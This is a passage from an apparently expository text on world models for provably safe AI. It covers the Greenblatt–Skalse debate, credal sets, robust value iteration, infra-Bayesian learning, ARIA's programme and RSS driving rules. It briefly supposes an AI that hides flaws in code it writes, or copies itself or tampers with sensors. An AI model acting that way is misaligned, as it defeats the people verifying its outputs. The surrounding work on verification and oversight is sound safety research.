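1. To show that an AI's outputs are safe, the model has to predict the variables that the specification uses.
2. Arbitrary intermediate variables can affect those variables.
3. Predicting the safety variables is therefore about as hard as predicting the world.
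4. Making the model conservative doesn't help much, because a model that cannot tell safe outputs from dangerous ones has to reject them all.

The model therefore needs nearly as much intelligence as the AI. Greenblatt compares the task to building a text predictor that has to match a strong AI only on lower-case versions of scientific papers. He thinks this is just as hard as predicting text in general, though it sounds narrower. He also doubts that anyone could prove much about a simulation so detailed that even running it on many inputs is impractical.

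Skalse argues that the model only has to predict the variables that matter to the specification, and only for outputs that the AI may actually produce. In his view, needing to model intermediate variables does not mean needing to model the whole world. He notes that cryptographers can prove a protocol unbreakable, given some assumptions, without a complete model of the people who use it. Engineers can likewise prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given magnitude without modelling everything about the earth's climate. He expects that claims such as "the AI will never copy itself to an external computer" or "the AI will never tamper with this sensor" might not need very detailed models either.

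Skalse's examples work because somebody has cut the cone of influence, leaving the causes of some variables out of the model. Bridge engineers take an earthquake's magnitude as given and don't try to predict when one will come. Cryptographers typically assume the attacker can do anything within a limit on computing power. Greenblatt is right that intermediate variables matter, but engineers don't need to predict a variable if the specification holds for every value it can take. Greenblatt's text example has no such cut, because removing the capital letters from a scientific paper leaves the next word almost as difficult to predict.

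The disagreement is therefore about how often a suitable cut exists. Greenblatt's best evidence that there often isn't one is a case about software.

### Safe code and vulnerable code

A *zero-day* is a software vulnerability that defenders do not yet know about. Suppose an AI writes programs for the hospital pharmacy, and the specification limits the probability that an outsider takes control of the pharmacy's computers. A model that treats all new code as safe is unsound, while one that treats all new code as possibly vulnerable is sound but never lets the hospital run any. The second model gives a *vacuous guarantee*, which is true but too weak to permit or rule out anything useful. Greenblatt concludes that the model has to distinguish zero-days from safe code however conservative it is, and that this probably takes nearly as much intelligence as the AI has. If the AI is better than people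 at hiding flaws, the model would seem to need to be equally good at finding them.

This is a serious problem if the hospital has to rely on the model alone to judge the code. But it could instead require the AI to supply a proof with each program. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and Dalrymple and colleagues say that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for a checker. The model then needs to contain the meaning of the programming language, the conditions on the program's inputs and an account of what an attacker can do, but no sophisticated method for finding flaws. They propose much the same contents for one of their examples, in which an AI translates programs between programming languages.

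The hospital would have to reject any program without a proof, however harmless, including nearly all the software it already uses. The guarantee is still vacuous unless the AI can write useful programs and prove things about them, which depends on the AI's skill and not on the world model.

The proof also covers only the attacks in the model. An attacker might learn a secret from the timing of the program's responses, or phone a pharmacist and persuade her to reveal her password. A small model is enough for the specification "this program never writes outside its own memory", so Greenblatt's argument fails in that case. His argument is much stronger for "no outsider takes control of the pharmacy's computers", because the model then has to include hardware, staff and criminals.

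### What ordinary tools already do

Greenblatt accepted that people can check some outputs in specific ways, for instance by requiring an AI to verify that its code has no *side channels*, which are unintended leaks of information through things like response timing. But he replied that these cases show little about new world models, because conventional tools, such as formal software analysis and the methods of bridge design, already handle them. He wanted an interesting case that a purpose-built world model can check but conventional tools cannot.

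He asked Skalse to imagine a world model as smart as GPT-3, a language model from 2020, "but magically interpretable". He thought it would be useless. He thought a useful model would have to be smarter or have very different abilities, and he could not think of a plausible one that greatly extended what people can check without itself being smart.

The two largely agreed about GPT-3. Skalse doubted that such a model would help much with safety proofs, because GPT-3's abilities are wide but shallow, while most proofs need a model that is "narrow but deep". He gave the example of a model of the human body, which might settle many questions about an AI that develops drugs, even if that AI knows many things the model leaves out. He conceded that some complex safety properties would need a very smart model. But engineers can factor out most of the world in small cases, and he asked why they could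 not also do so on a medium or large scale.

A protocol or a bridge may need only a small model because engineers give it few points of contact with its surroundings, partly so that they can reason about it separately. Nobody designed the body that way, and a drug meant for the heart can damage the liver. A model of the body is still the most interesting case in the exchange, because it is beyond ordinary tools but seems to need far less detail than a model of everything. It is an open empirical question whether anyone can make such a model both sound and precise enough to approve some drugs, and neither side offers much evidence.

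For less demanding specifications, such as those about termination, approved channels and listed sequences, Skalse is right that small models suffice, and Greenblatt does not really dispute this. His rejoinder does count against any claim that these cases vindicate a new kind of world model, but it counts less against wider use of existing kinds. Dalrymple and colleagues say that proofs about even relatively simple properties of software currently demand a great deal of highly specialised labour. If AI greatly reduced that labour, people could verify many more systems with models no more sophisticated than those they use now. For harmful advice, Greenblatt's argument seems correct, and the paper's own remarks about that case support it.

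Skalse also argues from the example of chess, whose rules are much simpler than a policy for playing it well. To prove that a chess AI cannot lose within *n* moves, the verifier needs the rules and the AI's policy, and it must consider every legal move the opponent could make. A model of the rules contains no chess strategy, so a world model can be far less capable than the AI it is used to check. The proof may still be enormous, because if the opponent has about 30 legal moves each time, there are about 24 million possible lines of play after five of the opponent's moves and about 600 trillion after ten. Chess is also an unusually easy example because its specification concerns only the board, so the rules don't cover an AI that wins by persuading its opponent to resign.

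More generally, Dalrymple and colleagues note that in many of the most worrying scenarios, an AI makes complicated plans and carries them out reliably. They infer that if AI can become powerful enough to be a serious danger, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. That seems plausible, but it only shows that a model about as capable as the AI could exist. Greenblatt doubted whether anyone could build one that people can interpret and prove things about.

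### Restricting the outputs and the time horizon

Engineers who can't build a bigger model can sometimes restrict the system's outputs instead. The relevance criterion concerns only permitted outputs, so the model has to contain less when fewer are permitted. If the engineers have not measured the floor, they have to allow up to 4 m for the cart to stop from 2 m/s. Stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, so a cart limited to 0.5 m/s never needs more than about 0.25 m. The engineers can allow that distance everywhere, and the model doesn't have to include which floors are wet. However, a 200 m run then takes nearly seven minutes instead of less than two.

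Dalrymple and colleagues describe a much stricter restriction for an AI that would automate verification work. It would interact only with a theorem prover, software that checks formal proofs, and could only add proved statements to a library. A model of its direct effects would need to cover little beyond the prover. But such an AI couldn't drive a cart or talk to a patient, and it would still affect the world indirectly once people acted on its theorems.

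A shorter time horizon also reduces the detail the model needs. In one second the cart can travel 2 m and a person walking at 1.5 m/s can cover 1.5 m, so a one-second proof can ignore anyone who starts more than about 3.5 m away. For a one-minute proof that distance grows to 210 m, so the model might have to include people in most of the hospital. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that operators could approve a system for a limited period. The system would shut down or switch to a safe mode unless the verifier approved it again before the period ended.

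A proof that covers only a short period still has to consider where the system will be when that period ends. A cart moving at 2 m/s and 10 cm from a patient has not hit anyone yet, but it is too late to brake. The engineers therefore also need to require that the cart can always stop safely when its approval expires, and the proof of this must again include the floor. Disabling a controller is not always safe, for example in a self-driving car at speed, so the paper proposes a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state. The backup would rely on weaker assumptions about the surroundings. For self-driving cars, the paper also proposes a full specification in listed scenarios and a smaller core specification outside them.

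Slow harms are harder to catch. Nurses may take months to become careless around the cart. Every one-second proof could be based on their old habits and still pass while the danger grew. Covering that kind of harm requires modeling how the nurses' behavior changes over those months.

Kolly and Segerie report that Dalrymple's early plan accepted limits of this kind. He was optimistic about finding requirements that would keep people safe for a few weeks, until somebody found a better solution. He compared this to protecting your hearing, where you can be confident that your ears are safe if the sound stays below 80 decibels, even without a deep understanding of music. A model for that specification needs the sound pressure at the ear and can leave out the melody. But the AI in his plan would have great influence over the world, and Kolly and Segerie warn that relying on a partial solution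 for decades could be risky.

Dalrymple also wanted the specification to stop the AI from crossing certain boundaries, including the one between a person's body and its surroundings. He thought such rules could make human survival highly probable without much ethics in the specification. They would also limit the AI's uses. He expected the AI could help prevent deaths from violence and pandemics, but probably not from cancer, because cancer develops inside the body's boundary.

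## Chance, nondeterminism and sets of probabilities

After engineers decide what a world model must contain, they must decide how to represent what they don't know. The delivery cart's brakes sometimes slip, and maintenance records may show how often. People also step out of side corridors, but how often may depend on the ward, the hour and how much they trust the cart. Dalrymple and colleagues say a key challenge is to build a world model that handles both Bayesian uncertainty, which one probability distribution can express, and Knightian uncertainty, for which no single distribution is justified.

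### Three ways to write down an unknown

The simplest way is to use a single probability distribution. For example, the model might assign a probability of 0.1 to somebody stepping out at a given crossing. This is called *stochasticity*, and the board game with the raven used it.

A model can also use *nondeterminism*, as the corridor model with 1 m cells did. It then includes both possibilities, that somebody steps out and that nobody does, without assigning a probability to either. The term comes from automata theory and doesn't mean "random" here.

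A set of distributions lies between these two. The model might limit the probability of somebody stepping out to between 0.05 and 0.2, without giving any value in the range more weight than another. Such a set is a *credal set* if it includes its boundary and every mixture of its members. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, credit the name to Isaac Levi and the general theory to Peter Walley.

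Liell-Cock and Staton (2026), in *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely (Functional Pearl)*, illustrate credal sets with Daniel Ellsberg's well-known urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in unknown proportion. The probability of red is 1/3. The probability of green could be anything from 0 to 2/3, and the probability of blue is 2/3 minus that of green. Most people would rather bet on red than on green or on blue. No single distribution justifies this, because green and blue would each need a probability below 1/3, and together they have 2/3.

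A credal set gives each event a lower and an upper probability. For green these are 0 and 2/3. A safety proof uses the upper probability of harm. For a quantity *f* that people want to be large, such as a reward, the cautious figure is the lowest expected value over the set Ψ:

$$\mathbb{E}_\Psi[f] = \min_{\mu\in\Psi}\mathbb{E}_\mu[f].$$

Expected value is linear in the probability distribution. If the set of distributions has finitely many corners, the minimum expected value is therefore reached at a corner, and a checker only needs to evaluate the corners.

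Credal sets include the other two representations as special cases. A single distribution is a set with one member. Nondeterminism between two outcomes gives the same worst case as the set of all distributions over them, whose corners are the two distributions that make one outcome certain.

### The worst case at every step

In a *robust* Markov decision process, the current state and action determine a set of distributions over the next state rather than a single distribution. An *interval* Markov decision process is the common case in which each probability has a lower and an upper limit.

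The calculation imagines an adversary who picks the most harmful distribution in the set at every step. Write 𝒫(*s*, *a*) for the set that belongs to state *s* and action *a*, and *V*ₖ(*s*) for the highest probability of reaching a bad state within *k* steps. Then

$$V_{k+1}(s) = \max_a \;\max_{p\,\in\,\mathcal{P}(s,a)} \;\sum_{s'} p(s')\,V_k(s'),$$

where *V* is always 1 in the bad states and *V*₀ is 0 everywhere else. Applying this equation again and again is *robust value iteration*. If the engineers are choosing the cart's actions and not checking a policy they already have, the first maximum becomes a minimum.

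With intervals, the inner maximum is easy to find. The checker gives every next state its lower limit, then assigns the remaining probability to the most dangerous states first, up to their upper limits. Suppose a braking cart stops safely with probability at least 0.9, hits somebody with probability at most 0.05, and stops with probability at most 0.08 in a spot where the later risk is 0.1. The checker assigns 0.9 to the safe stop, 0.05 to the collision and the remaining 0.05 to the risky spot, so the worst-case risk is 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.055.

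The same method gives guarantees of success if we replace the maxima with minima. Liell-Cock and Staton describe a robot that has two moves to get from point 0 through point 1 to point 2. Each move succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. With one move left, a robot at point 1 has at least a 0.6 chance of reaching point 2, and a robot at point 0 has none. From point 0 with two moves left, the robot's chance is therefore at least 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and at most 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

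### Three answers for the cart

The cart's specification limits the probability of a collision to 0.0005 per run. Suppose the brakes slip in 1 of 10,000 emergency stops, that every slip causes a collision, and that the 10 crossings are independent. If somebody steps out at each crossing with probability *q* and the brakes slip with probability *r*, the probability of a collision during the run is

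$$1-(1-qr)^{10}\approx 10\,qr .$$

| People at each crossing | Slip rate | Highest collision probability per run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step out with probability 0.1 | 0.0001 | About 0.0001 | Passes |
| May step out or not | 0.0001 | About 0.0010 | Fails |
| May step out or not | Between 0.00005 and 0.0002 | About 0.0020 | Fails |
| Step out with a probability between 0 and 0.25 | Between 0.00005 and 0.0002 | Just under 0.0005 | Passes |

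The first two rows have the same cart and brakes, but in the second the adversary sends somebody out at every crossing, which multiplies the answer by ten. With these brakes, the engineers therefore can't prove that the cart stays within the limit without making a claim about how people behave, though this doesn't show that the cart is dangerous.

The claim about people is weaker in the last row than in the first, and the cart still passes. The hospital could also fit brakes that slip in at most 1 of 20,000 emergency stops. The cart would then pass even if somebody stepped out every time, so nobody would have to study the walkers. The limits on the slip rate need separate justification, usually from test data.

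### A fixed unknown and a changing one

Saying that a probability lies in a range, such as "between 0 and 1", can mean two things. If a coin has a fixed but unknown probability *p* of heads, the probability of "heads then tails" is *p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 1/4. If the coin's bias may change between tosses, the probability of heads could be 1 for the first toss and 0 for the second, so the probability of "heads then tails" could be as high as 1.

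Robust value iteration chooses the distribution separately at each step, so it computes the second answer, 1. This is still a valid upper bound for a coin with a fixed bias, because the adversary can choose the same bias every time, but it is much less useful than 1/4.

For the cart's slip rate, the two readings give the same result. The most harmful rate is 0.0002 at every crossing, so an adversary who could vary it would have no reason to. The readings give different results when different values do harm at different moments. Suppose a slippery floor makes the cart slide past its stopping line and a grippy one makes a tall stack of linen topple. The cart can slide at one crossing and drop its load at the next only if the floor's grip changes between them. If the grip is the same everywhere, a model that allows a fresh choice of grip at each crossing includes that sequence even though it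 can't happen.

The difference also matters to a system that learns. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on a *bandit*, a problem in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options (called arms) and sees the resulting reward. The first arm gave a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism chose both probabilities afresh in every round. The agent always picked the second arm, which guarantees a reward at least 40% of the time on average, and would have kept doing so however often the first arm did better. Aryal and colleagues consider this correct, because the mechanism might make the first arm do well only until the agent switches to it. If the probabilities were fixed, always picking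 the second arm would be needlessly cautious, since trying both arms for a while would usually show which was better.

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, let the environment make a new choice each time, which can depend on everything that has happened so far. In one of their examples, a household robot, fixed distributions describe the robot's own movements fairly well, but the people around it may respond to past interactions with it in ways that are hard to predict. In the cart example, too, allowing a new choice each time is a better way to model the nurses than the brakes.

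### What the adversary has seen

The order of events in a model also matters. Suppose an adversary tries to name the side a fair coin lands on. An adversary who chooses after seeing the result is always right, while one who chooses before the toss is right half the time.

Suppose the hospital knows that exactly one visitor will step out during a run, at one of the 10 crossings, but not which. If the visitor's choice can't depend on the brakes, the collision probability is 0.0001 and the cart passes. Now suppose an engineer has the model draw all 10 brake results at the start of the run. The adversary who controls the visitor can then send the visitor out at a crossing where the brakes will slip, if there is one. There is one in about 1 run in 1,000, so the worst-case collision probability rises to about 0.0010 and the cart fails. If all the uncertainty were probabilistic, drawing the brake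 results early would have made no difference.

### Joining models that contain unknowns

These two traps make it hard to build a large world model from smaller ones. Suppose a cleaner has mopped one of two corridors, nobody knows which, and the cart picks a corridor by a fair random draw. As in the earlier example, a braking cart slides into the crossing with probability 0.03 on a wet floor and 0.01 on a dry one. Whichever corridor is wet, the cart has an even chance of being in it, so the probability of a slide during one emergency stop is exactly 0.02.

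Now suppose one engineer models the east corridor and another the west, each leaving open whether their corridor is wet or dry. The joined model allows both corridors to be wet, so the worst case becomes 0.03. This model is sound, but it omits the fact that only one corridor is wet. If the specification allows at most 0.025, a cart that actually meets it will now fail verification.

More careful engineers would use a single unknown, but they can still lose the connection between the corridors by rearranging the program. Liell-Cock and Staton (2024), in *Compositional imprecise probability*, show this with a program about colours, and their argument carries over to the cleaner. The program starts with one unknown, *x*, for which corridor is wet, and then draws the cart's corridor at random. The rearrangement goes like this:

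1. Neither line uses the other's result, so swap them. The program now draws the cart's corridor first.
2. What follows is a choice between an east branch and a west branch, and both need *x*. Move the line that introduces *x* into each branch.
3. A variable in one branch has no effect on the other branch, so rename the one in the west branch *y*.
4. Move both lines back to the top.

The program now has two unknowns, and its worst case has risen from 0.02 to 0.03. Programmers often make such changes, and every step is valid if *x* is an ordinary random draw. But here the unknown had to come before the cart's choice or be the same in both branches, and the program's text didn't make either requirement clear.

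Liell-Cock and Staton show that if a language allows all these steps, it can't distinguish the program with one unknown from the program with two. The usual approach, in which a program's meaning is a credal set, does distinguish them, but swapping two unrelated lines can then change the result. Gürtler and Kaminski (2026), in *noDice*, warn that a naive mixture of chance and nondeterminism has a worse problem. Joining part A to an assembled B and C may give a different result from joining an assembled A and B to part C. Teams building a world model together would need to know the order in which the others had assembled their parts.

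### Giving each unknown a name

Liell-Cock and Staton remedy this by naming each nondeterministic choice. Two draws with the same name are the same choice wherever they appear in the program, and draws with different names are independent. In the example, the engineers would name the choice "cleaner". Step 3 can still rename the variable, but both branches keep using the choice named "cleaner", so step 4 can't turn it into two choices.

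In mathematical terms, if *A* is the set of names and *X* the set of outcomes, a program's meaning is a function

$$2^A \to D(X),$$

which gives one probability distribution over outcomes for each way of settling the named yes-or-no choices. With the single name "cleaner" there are two settings, and the probability of a slide is 0.02 in both. With separate names for the two corridors there are four settings: 0.03 if both are wet, 0.01 if both are dry, and 0.02 in the other two cases. Mixing the distributions for all the settings gives the credal set.

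They prove two theorems about this approach. The first is that a program assembled with names never has wider bounds than the same program assembled from plain credal sets. Its bounds are sometimes narrower, because the plain version lets the adversary make a later choice differently for each intermediate result. The second theorem rules out a simpler theory of the same kind, because treating any more programs as equal would either confuse different credal sets or break the rules for rearranging programs. The 2024 theory covers only finitely many outcomes. It also treats each unknown as a single draw from an urn that nobody uses again, so it doesn't describe how to learn an urn's contents from repeated draws.

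Their 2026 paper implements the theory as a working language, Imp, in about 1,200 lines of the programming language Haskell. The compiler rejects a program in which two pieces of code run one after the other and both use the name "a", because the second "a" could mean the same draw or a new one. To use the same robot model for two moves, for instance, the programmer has to tag its unknowns "move1" and "move2".

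Imp first translates a program into a *binary decision diagram*, a compact chart of which yes-or-no choices lead to which outcome. An ordinary random choice has a fixed weight in the chart, and an unknown one has a weight that stays open. A checker can then find the bounds in three ways:

- It can try every corner. This is exact, but *k* unknowns have 2ᵏ corners, so 20 unknowns need about a million passes.
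- It can carry a lower and an upper limit through the chart in a single pass. This is fast and sound but often loose, because the calculation forgets that two branches share an unknown. In one example the true expected score is exactly 0 and the method gives a range from −5 to 5.
- It can follow the slope of the score towards the worst case, as programs do when they train neural networks. This is also fast, but it may stop at a point that isn't the worst.

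The last method is risky for safety work, because a search that can miss the worst case may find a violation but can't rule one out. Liell-Cock and Staton demonstrate the method on a robot that has two moves to cross a road and scores 10 for ending on the far side, −10 for the middle and 0 for the near side. They report a worst expected score of 4.5. Their printed dynamics let the robot move forward with a probability as low as 0.5. If the probability is 0.5 on both moves and the robot never goes backwards, it ends on the far side with probability 0.25 and in the middle with probability 0.5, for an expected score of −2.5. The reported figure therefore isn't the worst case of the printed program, though perhaps it comes from another version.

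No cleverer method is likely to avoid the trade-off altogether, because computing exact bounds is #P-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Liell-Cock and Staton suggest that many models may have few enough unknowns for the exact method, but their examples are tiny. One of them, the Monty Hall puzzle, shows a benefit of keeping unknowns explicit. A game-show host opens a losing door and offers the contestant a switch, and nobody knows which door the host prefers when there are two to choose from. Imp returns exactly 2/3 for the chance of winning by switching, which proves that the host's preference doesn't affect that chance.

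According to Liell-Cock and Staton, *noDice* has state-of-the-art algorithms for computing bounds but lacks named choices, so swapping unrelated lines can change a program's meaning. *Graded String Diagrams with Applications in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2025) presents a language for drawing such models as diagrams. This language also lacks named choices, which makes it less expressive.

### Learning from partial descriptions

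Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, uses sets of probabilities for a different purpose. A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses about its environment, gives each a probability (the *prior*), and adjusts these probabilities as data come in. The strongest guarantees for such learners assume that the true hypothesis is on the list. Aryal and colleagues argue that this assumption is implausible in a world that contains the learner itself and other systems at least as complex. If the true hypothesis is missing, the learner can become very confident in a false one.

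An infra-Bayesian hypothesis describes only part of the environment. For each action it gives a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions over outcomes, and it counts as true if the real distribution is always in that set. A hypothesis about the cart could describe the brakes closely and allow the walkers to do anything. The learner prefers the action with the best expected result under the worst distribution in its set.

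Appel and Kosoy measure success by *regret*. Suppose somebody knew the true hypothesis, though not the adversary's choices, and could guarantee an average reward of *V\** per round. Over *T* rounds, the regret is

$$R_T = T\,V^* - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big],$$

where *r*ₜ is the reward that the learner actually gets in round *t*. If regret grows like √*T*, the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. After a million rounds it is about a thousandth of a unit, times a constant.

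Credal sets are awkward to update, as Ellsberg's urn shows. Suppose a player must name red or green, and wins £1 if the ball drawn is either that colour or blue. Before the draw, naming green guarantees a 2/3 chance of winning. Naming red guarantees only 1/3, because there may be no blue balls, so the player plans to name green.

The player then learns that the ball isn't blue. If the player updates every distribution in the set by Bayes' rule, the probability of red is at least 1/3, while the probability of green may be 0. A cautious player now switches to red, against the plan.

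The infra-Bayesian update avoids this by recording what the player would have won in the cases that didn't happen. Let *g* be the probability of green in one of the distributions. After the news, red keeps its weight of 1/3 and green its weight of *g*, and the player adds an offset of 2/3 − *g*, the expected winnings from blue. Naming green is then worth *g* + (2/3 − *g*) = 2/3. Naming red is worth 1/3 + (2/3 − *g*) = 1 − *g*, which can be as low as 1/3, so the player sticks to green. The updated belief depends on the bet as well as on the evidence, which is odd by Bayesian standards.

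### How well the learners work

Appel and Kosoy prove regret bounds for a broad class of these problems. For robust Markov decision processes with finitely many states, their bound grows as √*T*, compared with *T* to the power 2/3 in an earlier result. But their algorithm isn't computationally efficient.

In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak gave the first efficient learner for a special case. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that the average outcome of an action must satisfy. The simpler of their two methods plays one action for a whole block of rounds and averages the outcomes. It keeps a region of outcomes that it treats as possible, and enlarges the region when an average falls outside it. For the next block it chooses the action with the best worst case inside the region. Because the region starts small, these worst-case estimates are optimistic, and any average worse than the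 estimate falls outside the region and enlarges it. The learner never has to learn about outcomes that the adversary could have chosen but didn't. A refined version achieves √*T* regret in polynomial time. They also showed that several small generalisations are NP-hard, so this case is close to the limit of what a computer can do efficiently.

Low regret doesn't guarantee safety, because it bounds only the total shortfall. The learner can still make serious mistakes while it finds out which hypothesis is true, and the hospital can't let the cart learn from collisions. These results are more useful for judging whether a system can learn a credal set at all when nobody can write one down by hand.

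Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian agent of this kind, for problems without changing states. In one test, the agent chose between two arms, one of which paid out more often. In "risky" worlds, that arm also carried a small chance of losing 1,000. The agent assigned ordinary probabilities to the payouts but none to whether the world was risky. When 99 per cent of worlds were risky, its median regret was 9.6, the same as that of a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. A Bayesian agent that gave risky worlds a probability of only 1 per cent had a median regret of 610. Its catastrophe rate was 65 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for each of the other two.

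When 99 per cent of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. The infra-Bayesian agent avoided every catastrophe, while the Bayesian agent had a catastrophe rate of 1.5 per cent.

### What ARIA asks of a modelling language

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is paying for much of this work through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 thesis, Ammann sets out what a language for world models should be able to do. She wants a common foundation in which people can express and combine existing formalisms, such as differential equations and Markov processes, because choosing just one would limit the applications too early.

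The foundation should allow state spaces that are infinite, continuous or even infinite-dimensional, as long as they are σ-compact, a mild technical condition that the number line meets. Models may be deterministic, stochastic or nondeterministic, and the framework has to accommodate both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. Specifications should be able to cap the probability of harm relative to what would have happened if the system had done nothing. The language also has to express the certificates that prove a specification, and neural networks, since some of the systems to verify contain them. The deliverables include a precise definition of what every expression means, rules for joining models, and a file format that supports version control. Ammann compares the ambition to Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970, the theory behind most databases, but expects AI agents to be the heaviest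 users.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists 22 theory projects and says the intended output is a single definition of these languages, about as long as a dissertation. So far the teams' publications cover separate parts of it. Sam Staton leads one project, and both papers with Liell-Cock acknowledge the programme's support. The papers handle chance and nondeterminism together, but only for finitely many outcomes, and the 2026 paper calls continuous distributions a further challenge. Kosoy leads another project, on learning. David Jaz Myers and Matteo Capucci lead one each, and their joint rules for combining certificates do cover continuous motion. Combining these pieces in one language looks harder than developing them separately, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

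### One prior or a set of them

Some researchers would avoid most of this machinery by putting a probability on everything. An engineer who doesn't know the slip rate or whether people will step out can put a prior on each. Kosoy and Pathak acknowledge that a substantial body of theory supports representing a rational agent's beliefs this way. In practice, all four of the rearrangements above also work for ordinary probabilities without names, and evidence can narrow a prior until it is nearly certain. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a related approach that infers a probability distribution over whole theories of the world.

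A single prior also reflects how likely events are. The 0.0010 for the cart assumes that somebody steps out at all 10 crossings on every run. At 200 runs a day, that would mean 2,000 emergency stops, which ward staff would not believe. A hospital that insisted on covering this case might reject a cart that is safer than the porters it would replace. The regret of 39.6 in mostly safe worlds is a smaller example of the same problem.

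The argument against a single prior is that it makes the guarantee depend on a number that may have little evidence behind it. Suppose people step out at 30 per cent of crossings, and the engineers treat every slip rate between 0.00005 and 0.0002 as equally likely. The average rate is 0.000125, so the collision probability is about 0.0004 and the cart passes. But each hospital's brakes have one actual rate. If a hospital's rate is 0.0002, its true collision probability is 0.0006 on every run, however many runs there are. The proof averages that excess risk with the lower risk at other hospitals.

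The experiments support this objection only partly. The Bayesian agent that did badly had a prior that was wrong by a factor of 99, and the one with a good prior did as well as the infra-Bayesian agent. In the test with two ranges of payouts, Aryal and colleagues gave the Bayesian agents priors that were certain of one extreme case, and they point out that with a uniform prior, a Bayesian agent would have picked the same arm as the infra-Bayesian one. So a sensible prior is often good enough. But a verifier can't tell from the proof whether the prior was sensible, and past frequencies are a poor guide if the AI system or the people around it respond to gaps in the model.

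A credal set also rests on assumptions, since somebody has to defend its limits. But engineers can use different representations for different parts of the model. They can use a single probability or a narrow interval for brakes that wear slowly and have a long test record. For people who may change their habits in response to the cart, they need a wide interval or no probabilities at all. With the cart's figures, the hospital then has to defend the claim that people step out at no more than a quarter of crossings, which is much easier than defending a figure of exactly a tenth.

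## Modelling people and other systems that cannot be predicted

The claim that people step out at no more than a quarter of crossings is a small theory of human behaviour. Other specifications depend on people in much more complicated ways. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that world models will often have to include human behaviour, but they doubt that anyone can model it both accurately and readably. They point out that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. For example, a model that predicts what a chemist will write next would have to be able to do chemistry.

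They therefore suggest describing what people might do instead of predicting what they will do. The model gives each person a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier checks whether the specification holds for every combination. This is nondeterminism applied to people, although a behaviour in the set can itself be probabilistic.

Such a set can be easy to read even when people's behaviour is hard to predict. "Nobody in this corridor moves faster than 3 m/s" fits on one line and applies to tired nurses as well as alert ones. People's habits can also change. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them, which would undermine safety figures from earlier driving. A proof that covers a set of behaviours would still hold after such a change, provided the set includes the new behaviour.

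### A safe following distance

Self-driving cars are a well-developed example. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that come with proofs. All three worked at Mobileye, which makes driving technology.

"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" argues that neither road tests nor simulation can establish that a car's decisions are safe. To show by driving that a car causes at most one death per billion hours, a company would need about 30 billion miles, and it would have to start again after every change to the software. A simulator has to model human drivers, and even if it is accurate for the current software, the next version might occasionally do something odd that confuses real drivers but not simulated ones.

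RSS avoids predicting drivers. When one car follows another in a single lane, the rule needs only a limit on how hard the car in front might brake. The minimum safe gap is

$$d = v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2B},$$

or zero if this is negative. Here *v*ᵣ is the speed of the rear car and *v*_f that of the front car. The terms have these meanings:

- *v*ᵣρ is the distance the rear car covers at its present speed during its response time, ρ.
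- ½*a*ρ² is the extra distance it covers if it accelerates at up to *a* during that time.
- (*v*ᵣ + *a*ρ)²/2*b* is its stopping distance from the speed it has then reached, if it brakes at a rate of at least *b*.
- *v*_f²/2*B* is the stopping distance of the front car if it brakes at *B*, the hardest braking that the model allows.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 1 s, *a* is 2 m/s² and *b* is 4 m/s². If the front car may brake at up to 8 m/s², the gap has to be 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m.

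The driver in front could also brake gently or in bursts, but the proof doesn't have to consider every pattern separately, because the hardest braking gives the front car its shortest stopping distance. With that braking, once the two cars reach the same speed, the front car stays slower and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, so comparing the two stopping distances is enough.

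Whenever the gap becomes too small, the rear car may accelerate at up to *a* for the response time, and must then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the one in front, as long as the car in front respects the limit and doesn't reverse. In traffic, the car works out a limit on its own acceleration for each neighbour and obeys the strictest, so it doesn't have to analyse their behaviour jointly.

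*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalizes RSS in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems with continuous motion. The model leaves the control choices nondeterministic, and the proof rules out collisions along the direction of the lane.

### The limit on braking is a claim about people

If the only change is to assume that the driver in front brakes at no more than 6 m/s², the required gap falls to about 48.2 m. If that driver then brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car could follow every rule and still hit the front car at about 8 m/s.

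A higher limit covers more drivers but takes up more road. The last column assumes cars 4.5 m long, all at the minimum gap.

| Hardest braking the model allows | Minimum gap at 20 m/s | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 48.2 m | About 1,370 |
| 8 m/s² | 56.5 m | About 1,180 |
| No limit | 81.5 m | About 840 |

Without an assumed limit on how hard the car ahead can brake, the rear car has to treat it as if it were already standing still, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set the limit, because it determines what every driver, human or robotic, may assume about the others.

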